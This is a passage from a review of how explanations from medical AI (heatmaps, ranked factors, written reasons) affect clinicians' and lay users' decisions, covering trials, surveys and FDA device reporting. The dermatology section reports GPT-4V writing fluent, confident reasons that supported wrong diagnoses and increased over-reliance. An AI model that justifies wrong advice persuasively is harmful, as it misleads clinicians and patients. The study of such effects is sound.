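A heatmap made from gradients often looks scattered when the gradients are erratic, and a radiologist who sees specks of colour outside the body has reason to doubt it. Written reasons lack this visible sign of trouble, because their grammar and medical vocabulary come from training on text and don't depend on whether the model has interpreted the scan correctly. The sentence "there are no suspicious masses" reads equally well for a clear mammogram, a misread one and a grey rectangle. Grad-CAM and ranked lists share this weakness to some extent, because a smooth patch of colour or a list of five factors looks the same whether or not the scores behind it are stable.

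Text does have the advantage of making specific claims. A doctor can check whether a tumour is really on the left, or notice that a "normal" breast doesn't fit category 0. But checking requires reading the scan or the record independently, and it can only catch false statements. In the case of the 19-year-old, every fact in the explanation could have been true, and the doctor would still not have learned that her mental status influenced the answer most.

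## Experiments with clinicians shown right and wrong AI advice

The tests so far compared explanations with models, images and expert outlines. Whether a wrong explanation affects patients also depends on what clinicians do after seeing it.

To measure the effect of explanations, researchers need at least three conditions: clinicians working without AI, with the model's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus its explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from images in these three stages. Seeing the prediction alone cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Without that stage, the researchers could have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

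These experiments need to include some wrong predictions, because an explanation that simply makes people follow advice more often will look helpful when the advice is right.

A prediction and its explanation can fail separately, which gives four combinations.

| Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model detects pneumonia and the heatmap marks it |
| Right | Wrong | The model detects pneumonia, but noise has moved the heatmap to the healthy lung |
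| Wrong | Reveals the error | The model predicts pneumonia because the patient is old, and the heatmap marks the bones |
| Wrong | Supports the error | The model calls a harmless mole a melanoma, and the text describes an irregular border |

Ordinary noise can produce a right prediction with a wrong explanation, but most experiments with clinicians have tested the other combinations.

### A biased model with a revealing heatmap

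In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The University of Michigan describes it in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians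 (226) also saw heatmaps.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

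The heatmaps for the biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to benefit from this, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was using the patient's age to predict pneumonia. Jabbour gives a similar reason for the result, saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

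With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps clearly didn't undo the whole 11.3-point loss, but they may have recovered more than half of it or made it slightly worse. The apparent 1.5-point gain from adding heatmaps to the standard model could also easily be chance.

The size of the loss is more certain. When clinicians saw predictions alone, a biased model lowered their accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it.

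### Explanations beside mostly correct advice

Dermatologists have gained a little from explanations that use their own vocabulary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) presents a system that looks for the visible features dermatologists use. The system predicts melanoma if it detects at least two of these features, then names them in text and outlines where it found them. The researchers trained it on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. Because the system bases its diagnosis on these features, its explanation is tied more closely to the prediction than a post-hoc heatmap is.

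The 2023 experiment had 116 clinicians diagnose skin images, always first without AI, then with predictions, and finally with explanations as well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports a similar comparison with 76 dermatologists and adds eye tracking. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with predictions alone, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). If this experiment also showed explanations last, some of the gain may have come from practice. More experienced dermatologists gained no more or less than others. The dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI or when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

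The form of an explanation can matter as much as whether one is given. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays online with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

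When the advice was right, the physicians' diagnoses were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a small difference that could be due to chance. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than a prediction alone.

The boxes changed physicians' diagnoses without making the physicians feel more confident or rate the advice as more useful. Nicolson and colleagues cite a similar result from Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians rated an explanation and how much it influenced them. Asking clinicians whether they find an explanation useful is therefore a poor way to learn how it affects their decisions.

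### Lay users and fluent reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared an AI prediction shown alone with three kinds of explanation. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. For every participant, the AI was right on 10 photographs and wrong on two.

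All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written reason from GPT-4V (an older model that can process images), or nothing else. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This is the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out.

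| Display | Gain when the AI was right | Loss when the AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 8.6 | 14.6 | 63% |
| Heatmap | 9.5 | 15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | 10.9 | 17.0 | 61% |
| Written reason | 13.4 | 21.1 | 61% |

If an explanation helped people judge the advice, the gain from correct advice would rise and the loss from wrong advice would shrink. Written reasons increased both by about half, so the break-even accuracy hardly changed. People followed the AI more often but became no better at telling when they should. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, advice with written reasons still raised their average accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. Judged only by these averages, written reasons would have seemed the best explanation.

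The extra loss from written reasons is less certain than it appears in the table. After adjusting for age, experience with skin disease and other factors, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice hurts lay users more than right advice helps them. This is partly because participants were right about 70% of the time without AI, so right advice could correct only the other 30% of their answers, while wrong advice could change any of the 70% from right to wrong.

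The AI mistook one dysplastic naevus, a harmless mole that looks unusual, for a melanoma. Working from that prediction, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Dermatologists do look for asymmetry in melanomas, and the statement could be roughly true of this mole. GPT-4V's explanations rarely described signs that weren't there. More often, they applied a real criterion to a feature that was only partly present or hard to see, which a lay reader has little chance of noticing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

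### Whether physicians resist wrong advice

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition and entered up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. The AI was correct in about 79% of cases. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. On average they did, with accuracy rising by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 when they also saw a written reason. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better, so the ranking could be due to chance. One advantage of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

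Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians were resilient, because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their accuracy started at 11.5% and couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times, even though the AI had misled them.

A better measure is how often physicians submit the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* uses this kind of measure for physicians who interview a simulated patient by voice.

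### Heatmaps that halved the errors

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more encouraging result from a mammogram study by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

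When radiologists saw a changed recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it afterwards, they revised their reading towards it in 33.9% and 17.2% of cases. For advice shown first, the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38 with heatmaps compared with without, where 1 would mean heatmaps had no effect. The researchers' adjusted model gives a smaller effect, 0.56.

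The errors in this study were of a different kind from those in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Pesapane and colleagues changed the recommendation after the model produced it. If the heatmaps still came from the unchanged model, the radiologists saw a false recommendation next to a heatmap for the original one, and the mismatch could have warned them. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same faulty computation, so they may well match.

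The radiologists were also reading the same mammograms for the third time when they saw the heatmaps, so practice may have helped. With only six radiologists, one or two could account for much of the effect.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is when people follow a system's output even though it is wrong. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for it, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

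The simplest interpretation is that an explanation makes people check less. In the experiment with 220 physicians, those who saw boxes marking part of the X-ray spent about 19 seconds on correct advice and 20 on wrong advice, compared with 23 and 24 seconds for those who saw comparison X-rays. They also moved towards the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. But a box also shows a physician where to look, so a proper check could take less time. Eye tracking could show whether the physicians examined the rest of the X-ray.

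Written reasons may persuade people because they are easy to follow. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers have to interpret a heatmap themselves, whereas a written reason connects the visible features to the diagnosis for them. Their best evidence comes from explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor. When the AI was right, lay users given a poor written reason did 11.7 points better than those given a poor heatmap. The poor reason can't have taught them much about the mole, so they probably just followed the AI more readily. This fits the suggestion, but the experiment didn't measure how easy people found the text to follow.

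Anchoring is another possible explanation, since someone who sees the AI's answer first may not move far enough away from it. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. Among lay users, the share they call deferential was 8.4 points higher when the AI's answer came first, though this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians given written reasons, the share was 19.0 points higher. They consider this clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but final accuracy was about the same in both orders. Pesapane's radiologists were also misled almost equally often whether the advice came before or after their own reading.

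Another problem is that Xu and colleagues call a person "deferential" if they got every case wrong on which the AI was wrong. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would get all of two or three such cases wrong about three times in four, even without looking at the AI's advice. Less skilled people are more likely to miss those cases anyway, so the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with follows partly from the definition.

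### Physicians who could have learned from their patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested wrong AI advice that came without an explanation. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled half of each physician's 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups of patients responded identically.

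In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
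| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Vinas and colleagues suggest that three biases combine. Physicians accept the label without question (automation bias). They then treat mainly the patients they expect to benefit (confirmation bias), which gives them one-sided evidence. Finally, they see many treated patients recover and credit the drug (a causal illusion).

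One-sided evidence explains only part of the result. With the useful drug, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. But with the useless drug, the average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. Roughly 70% of both treated and untreated patients recovered, yet the physicians rated the drug at 47.2. Some may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated patients.

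The experiments don't show that the AI label caused the problem. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public who were shown a classification that wasn't described as AI-based. Physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability made no significant difference either. Vinas and colleagues also accept that a doctor who knows nothing about the disease could sensibly follow the label. That is a fair defence of the treatment decisions at the start, but a weaker defence of the effectiveness ratings after 60 patients.

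The task was artificial, and an explanation might have changed the result in either direction. Still, the result suggests that hospitals shouldn't count on clinicians to discover a faulty model just by seeing what happens to their patients.

### Ignoring correct advice

The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied both errors with 125 participants who looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The conditions came in random order, so practice is less likely to explain differences between them than in the mammography experiment.

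Under-reliance on the AI reduced performance more than over-reliance did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, in which 50 participants were radiologists and the AI was right on 80% of scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With such advice, a reader who was right on 80% of scans without AI would be right on about 88%. This increase combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it overstates the effect of the annotations alone.

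Correct advice with annotations didn't significantly reduce reading time. That makes it less likely that the participants had simply stopped checking the scans.

Whether people make more mistakes by rejecting good advice or by following bad advice depends on how often the AI is right. Here the advice was right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, so someone who rejected 10% of the good advice would make four errors, while someone who followed 30% of the bad advice would make three. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily become the larger problem.

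The primary care physicians in the skin experiment may have relied far too little on the AI. With its help, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 33% of cases, but it would have been right in about 79% if they had copied the AI's diagnosis every time. They may have seemed to resist wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to follow any advice.

Relying more on AI isn't always an improvement, even when the AI is good. When 30 readers from the UK's National Health Service used a commercial system on 150 head CT scans, they detected 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%. But the share of normal scans they correctly called normal fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. A hospital has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra abnormality found.

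### Explanations degraded by ordinary noise

No published experiment appears to have tested how clinicians respond to explanations degraded by ordinary noise. Noise can change a heatmap while the diagnosis stays the same, and explanations can change how clinicians respond to advice. The idea that degraded explanations mislead clinicians is an inference from these two effects. Research on language models has a related gap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work mostly assessed whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influenced physicians.

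The likely effect depends on whether the clinician checks the heatmap. If image compression has moved the heatmap to the healthy lung, a radiologist who looks there and finds nothing might reject a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. A busier radiologist might accept the diagnosis without looking. The patient would then get the right treatment despite the wrong heatmap, unless the heatmap was also guiding a biopsy.

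The clinician would probably get no warning, because a screen usually shows only one heatmap and the radiologists in Zhang and colleagues' test usually failed to identify altered X-rays.

The poor written reasons in the skin experiment come closest to this situation, since they accompanied correct predictions and lay users followed them anyway. But those reasons were poor from the start rather than made worse by noise. The experiment with 220 physicians also varied the quality of explanations somewhat, because the researchers drew looser boxes when the simulated AI displayed lower confidence. When the advice was correct and the displayed confidence was low, radiologists still did better with boxes than with comparison X-rays, but other physicians did not. The displayed confidence changed together with the boxes, so the effect of the looser boxes alone is unknown.

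Online experiments also have limits. *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment on medical advice, cautions that a web-based tool can't fully capture the risk of a real decision. A radiologist might check a heatmap more carefully before a real biopsy, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

A direct test would change only the heatmap and keep the image and the prediction the same. Half of the clinicians would see the heatmap from the original image, and the others would see the one from a compressed copy. Both groups would see the original image, because otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of a worse heatmap from that of a worse image. Researchers would also need to ask the clinicians where the disease is, because a clinician can make the right diagnosis with the wrong location in mind.

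## Surveys, interviews and records of devices in use

Researchers can learn from surveys and interviews what clinicians want from explanations, what they believe about them, and what their hospitals give them. To judge whether clinicians' trust in an explanation is justified, researchers would have to compare that trust with the explanation's quality, but most surveys measure only trust.

### What clinicians want and believe

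In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day. They asked about trust, screen design, and what users need to know about the system. Both groups considered heatmaps and confidence levels essential. One radiologist said that heatmaps raised his confidence "because I can see what it saw". The audits don't support such a strong belief, since some heatmaps barely depend on the model. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score doesn't mean the heatmap is in the right place.

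Several radiologists said they read the X-ray and form a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then return to the X-ray. One said she is done if the AI marks the area she was already worried about, and investigates if it marks another area. This routine should catch many heatmaps that noise has moved to healthy tissue. It is less likely to catch a heatmap that marks the expected place for the wrong reason, as may have happened with the pneumothorax model that kept marking the upper right lung. The radiologists were also describing their own habits, which they may not follow on a busy day.

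Clinicians seem to want explanations most when the AI disagrees with them, according to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), which combines the results of many interview studies. They would therefore pay little attention to a wrong heatmap next to a correct diagnosis, which is the error that ordinary noise tends to cause.

The gastroenterologists in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) disagreed about whether they would use explanations in the clinic. One found Grad-CAM heatmaps useful for checking whether the model relied on the same area of the image as the doctor. Another objected that models don't necessarily process images the way doctors do, so a mismatch needn't mean that the model is wrong.

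Preferences also depend on how easy an explanation is to read. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three explanations of one prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure would suddenly worsen: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and an "anchor" (a short rule that is enough to produce the prediction). Most preferred the SHAP chart because they found it intuitive, and they considered the anchor too superficial. But if the developers had chosen an unsuitable background sample, the SHAP scores would have been misleading and the chart would have been just as easy to read.

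In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP scores "increases trust" in a heart-rhythm model's prediction. The study calls the ratings a strong validation of its approach but notes that they are not prospective clinical validation. A more informative survey would include some reports with shuffled scores, without telling the cardiologists. If they trusted those reports just as much, their ratings would not be evidence that the explanations were right.

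Some survey questions make a favourable answer more likely. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (2025) introduced doctors to explainable AI, using heatmaps of a brain tumour as an example, and then asked whether explainability would "build your confidence and make you feel more comfortable". A doctor who answers yes is predicting a feeling, which could be just as strong when the heatmap is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls unwarranted trust in a persuasive explanation the "white box paradox".

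Explanations don't always increase trust. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) summarises a review of ten studies, in which explanations raised clinicians' trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, trust could rise or fall depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was.

### Developers and clinicians in one intensive care unit

Clinicians and developers may want different things from the same explanation. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the design of a prediction program at University Hospital Zurich for about a year. It estimates the risk of delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm.

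The developers displayed Shapley values to help clinicians understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether a prediction made sense for the patient. For example, one senior physician wanted to know what the team had done on a day when the predicted risk was high, whether the patient had developed the condition, and whether a drug would lower the risk. Clinicians can't use the model to determine the last of these, because it learned correlations. Changing a laboratory value on the screen might lower the predicted risk even if the drug would not lower the patient's real risk.

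Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful, but their interviews suggest that the objection was to a complicated chart rather than to the values themselves. The senior physician rejected a chart of how each measurement's score changed over time, saying "I am not a mathematician", but said that a simpler bar chart of risk factors at admission made sense. Both charts showed Shapley values. This fits the German professionals' preference for a simple SHAP chart.

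The study reports a sample of 112 clinicians and developers. This is the sum of 95 survey responses, 6 focus group participants and 11 interviews, so it may count some people more than once. The study lists only four developers, all working on one program in one hospital, so the contrast between the two professions is a useful idea but not an established finding.

The study found that clinicians could trust a result that fitted established medical knowledge without understanding how the model had reached it. When the program gave weight to white blood cells, a resident who knew of no link with the condition wondered if it was a random correlation. These clinicians were judging whether an explanation was medically plausible rather than whether it was faithful to the model. That could expose a strange shortcut, but not an error that replaces one plausible reason with another. For example, if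 measurement error swapped lactate and breathing rate at the top of a sepsis patient's list of factors, both versions would look sensible.

### Fears about lost skills and invented information

Larger surveys tend to ask about AI in general. In a 2026 US survey, 74% of clinicians were concerned about "deskilling", the loss of clinical skills through relying on AI, and the same percentage were concerned about hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. Both figures appear in a 2 June press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026), which publishes UpToDate, a medical reference for clinicians.

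For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the market research company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from 11 to 14 March. The survey was about generative AI, so it is not evidence of what clinicians think about heatmaps or ranked factors. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in some of the answers. For example, 51% of clinicians ranked being "built by a trusted medical resource rather than a general tech company" among their top two priorities for an AI tool.

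The share of physicians worried about lost skills depends on whose skills the question is about. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). According to Today's Hospitalist's *Physician use of AI doubled since 2023*, 70% were concerned that trainees would lose skills, 40% that colleagues would, and 28% that they themselves would. Wolters Kluwer asked how concerned people were about deskilling without specifying whose, so many who said they were concerned may have been thinking of other people's skills.

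About half of the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey wanted AI to be required to show detailed reasoning, while 72% of doctors and 59% of nurses wanted clear citations and sources. Citations are probably more useful, because a doctor can open a cited article and check it, but can't check whether a written reason describes how the model reached its answer.

### Data scientists who met conflicting explanations

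The finding that 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations comes from interviews with data scientists, not clinicians. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 people who worked for technology and financial companies in the United States. The 84% is therefore 21 people, although Elangovan and Ting call the study large.

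The interviewees were also especially likely to notice conflicts, because 22 of the 25 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction. A clinician whose screen shows only a Grad-CAM heatmap will never see a conflict, even if another method would have marked the other lung. Few complaints from clinicians about conflicting explanations would therefore not show that the methods agree.

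Most of the data scientists said two explanations conflict if they list different top features, rank them differently, or differ on whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 thought it made no sense to compare the raw scores from different methods.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If developers of medical software choose the same way, the explanation a clinician sees may depend on a developer's habit.

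### What authorised devices display

Many clinicians who use AI receive no explanation. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

The best count of what products display is now rather old. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined the public summaries of 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. About 59% were triage products, which flag urgent scans for earlier reading by a doctor but don't mark a location or give any other reason. The other 43 or so could have shown an explanation. Marks on the image, such as boxes or heatmaps, were by far the most common kind. Five products described findings in words, five gave measurements such as lesion size, one showed similar past cases,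 and none offered counterfactuals.

McNamara and colleagues counted boxes and heatmaps together, so the number of products with heatmaps is unknown. The difference between boxes and heatmaps matters for safety. About 19% of the products were detection tools, whose main job is to mark suspicious areas. If such a tool misplaces a box, an ordinary accuracy test can count that as a detection error. But a test that scores only the diagnosis will miss a misplaced heatmap next to a correct diagnosis.

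McNamara and colleagues recorded what each product displays but not whether its manufacturer had tested the explanation. Newer reviews suggest that public summaries would often lack this information, because a manufacturer that doesn't publish basic figures is unlikely to publish how stable its heatmaps are. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the design of the supporting study was missing for 323 of 691 devices, and that only three had data on patient outcomes. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than one in five of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (how often a device detects disease and how often it correctly clears healthy patients).

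Manufacturers may have given regulators more information privately. But *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (2025) notes that regulators mainly judge a device by performance tests and documents about its development, without knowing how the model reaches its decisions. Elangovan and Ting point out that two cleared devices could make the same prediction for a patient and give contradictory reasons for it, only because they use different explanation methods. The devices' public summaries probably wouldn't help a hospital decide which reason to believe.

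### Why incident reports would miss misleading explanations

The way official records of device problems are organised makes misleading explanations hard to find. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked up 903 AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems reported by manufacturers, health workers and others, and in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries.

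| Where reports about the device appeared | Devices | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

More than 90% of the devices had no reports in either collection, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe, and even weaker evidence about its explanations. The researchers also stopped collecting reports on 31 August 2024, the last day a device could enter the study, so there was hardly any time for reports about the newest devices to come in.

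Ren and colleagues sorted the problems into standard categories, such as output, computer software, usage, and the interface between person and device. They list no category for explanations. A report about a misplaced heatmap could be in any of these categories, so their counts can't show whether anyone has reported harm from such a heatmap. Of the 77 devices with reports, 18 had at least one problem categorized as "insufficient information".

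Many cases would probably never reach a database. Suppose a model correctly detects a lung tumour, but image compression has moved the heatmap, and a doctor who relies on the heatmap takes a biopsy from healthy tissue. Because the diagnosis was right, nobody has an obvious reason to report the software, and the hospital may record the case as a biopsy that missed the tumour. To trace the mistake to the heatmap, an investigator would need to know what the doctor saw and whether it influenced where the needle went.

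If the hospital didn't save the heatmap, the investigator would have to recreate it, and the new one might be different. The developer may have updated the model since then, and some heatmap methods give a different result on each run. The hospital's archive may also store the image with different compression from the version the model analysed. The recreated heatmap could then mark the tumour correctly, and the investigator would wrongly rule out the software as the cause.

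*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* claims that staff can trace unusual decisions to their root causes when hospitals store attribution scores in audit logs. This is only partly true, because a saved heatmap would show what the doctor saw but would point to the wrong cause of the model's decision if it had low fidelity. Even with good records, blame can be hard to assign, because errors can come from the model, the way a hospital installed it, a shift in the data, or the clinician, as *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (2026) points out.

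An empty database would be weak evidence that misleading heatmaps do no harm. Suppose clinicians use a product on a million scans and a misleading heatmap harms one patient in every 20,000, or 50 patients in total. If someone recognises the heatmap's role in one in ten of these cases, and reports one in ten of the recognised cases, the expected number of reports is 0.5. There would then be about a 61% chance that the database contained no reports.

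## Validation needed before explanations guide clinical decisions

Official records are unlikely to reveal misleading explanations, so developers and hospitals need to test explanations before clinicians rely on them. Some researchers doubt that clinicians should see explanations at all.

### The dispute over showing explanations

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy, more transparent or less biased. They recommended rigorous internal and external validation of the model instead, and cautioned against making explanations a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) gives a related warning. Many medical models are too complex to understand directly, so a rule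 requiring explanations would in practice require post-hoc ones.

If researchers have tested a model on thousands of patients at several hospitals, a doctor can know how often its diagnoses are right, and a heatmap doesn't improve on that figure. But such a test doesn't measure whether the heatmap marks the right place. A doctor who uses the heatmap to aim a biopsy needle is relying on an output that the test did not validate.

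In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answered seven common criticisms of explanations. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since developers can do both. Their best argument is that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial begins. For example, the COVID-19 networks' heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to test the side letters.

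Ghassemi largely agrees on this point. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she argued that explanations should help people audit and monitor models. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to show explanations to clinicians.

Cinà and colleagues think that clinicians can also find faults, especially in models that use patient records, because a glucose level has a clear meaning on its own, unlike a highlighted patch of an image. If an explanation shows that a model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, the doctor has good reason to distrust its prediction for that patient. This check wouldn't help doctors find an error that looks medically plausible.

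Their reply about noise is weaker. They accept that noise can mislead explanation methods, but say that every technology has failure modes, which people can manage if they know about them. They also point out that researchers still use significance testing even though they often misuse p-values. But unlike a heatmap, a p-value has a stated error rate under its assumptions. Someone would have to measure how often explanation methods fail before clinicians could manage the failures.

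The evidence that explanations improve decisions is mixed. Annotations made readers of head CT scans less likely to reject good advice, but in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps didn't reliably protect clinicians from biased models. In another study that Ghassemi cited in her talk, people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when they couldn't. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) suggests that ranked factors could improve safety by drawing clinicians' attention to something they overlooked. In that study, 18 of 23 health professionals found the factors easy to interpret, but this doesn't show that the factors helped them catch errors.

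Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) object in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that physicians can't verify heatmaps or Shapley values for themselves, which is a good reason for someone else to verify them before physicians use them.

How much explanation a system needs may also depend on the stakes and the alternatives. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of the ethical arguments, describes the view that regions with few specialists could accept a lower standard of explanation if the system gave more people access to care. An accurate model without explanations may well be better than no specialist, but that does not by itself justify showing clinicians explanations that nobody has tested.

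### Four criteria from FDA researchers

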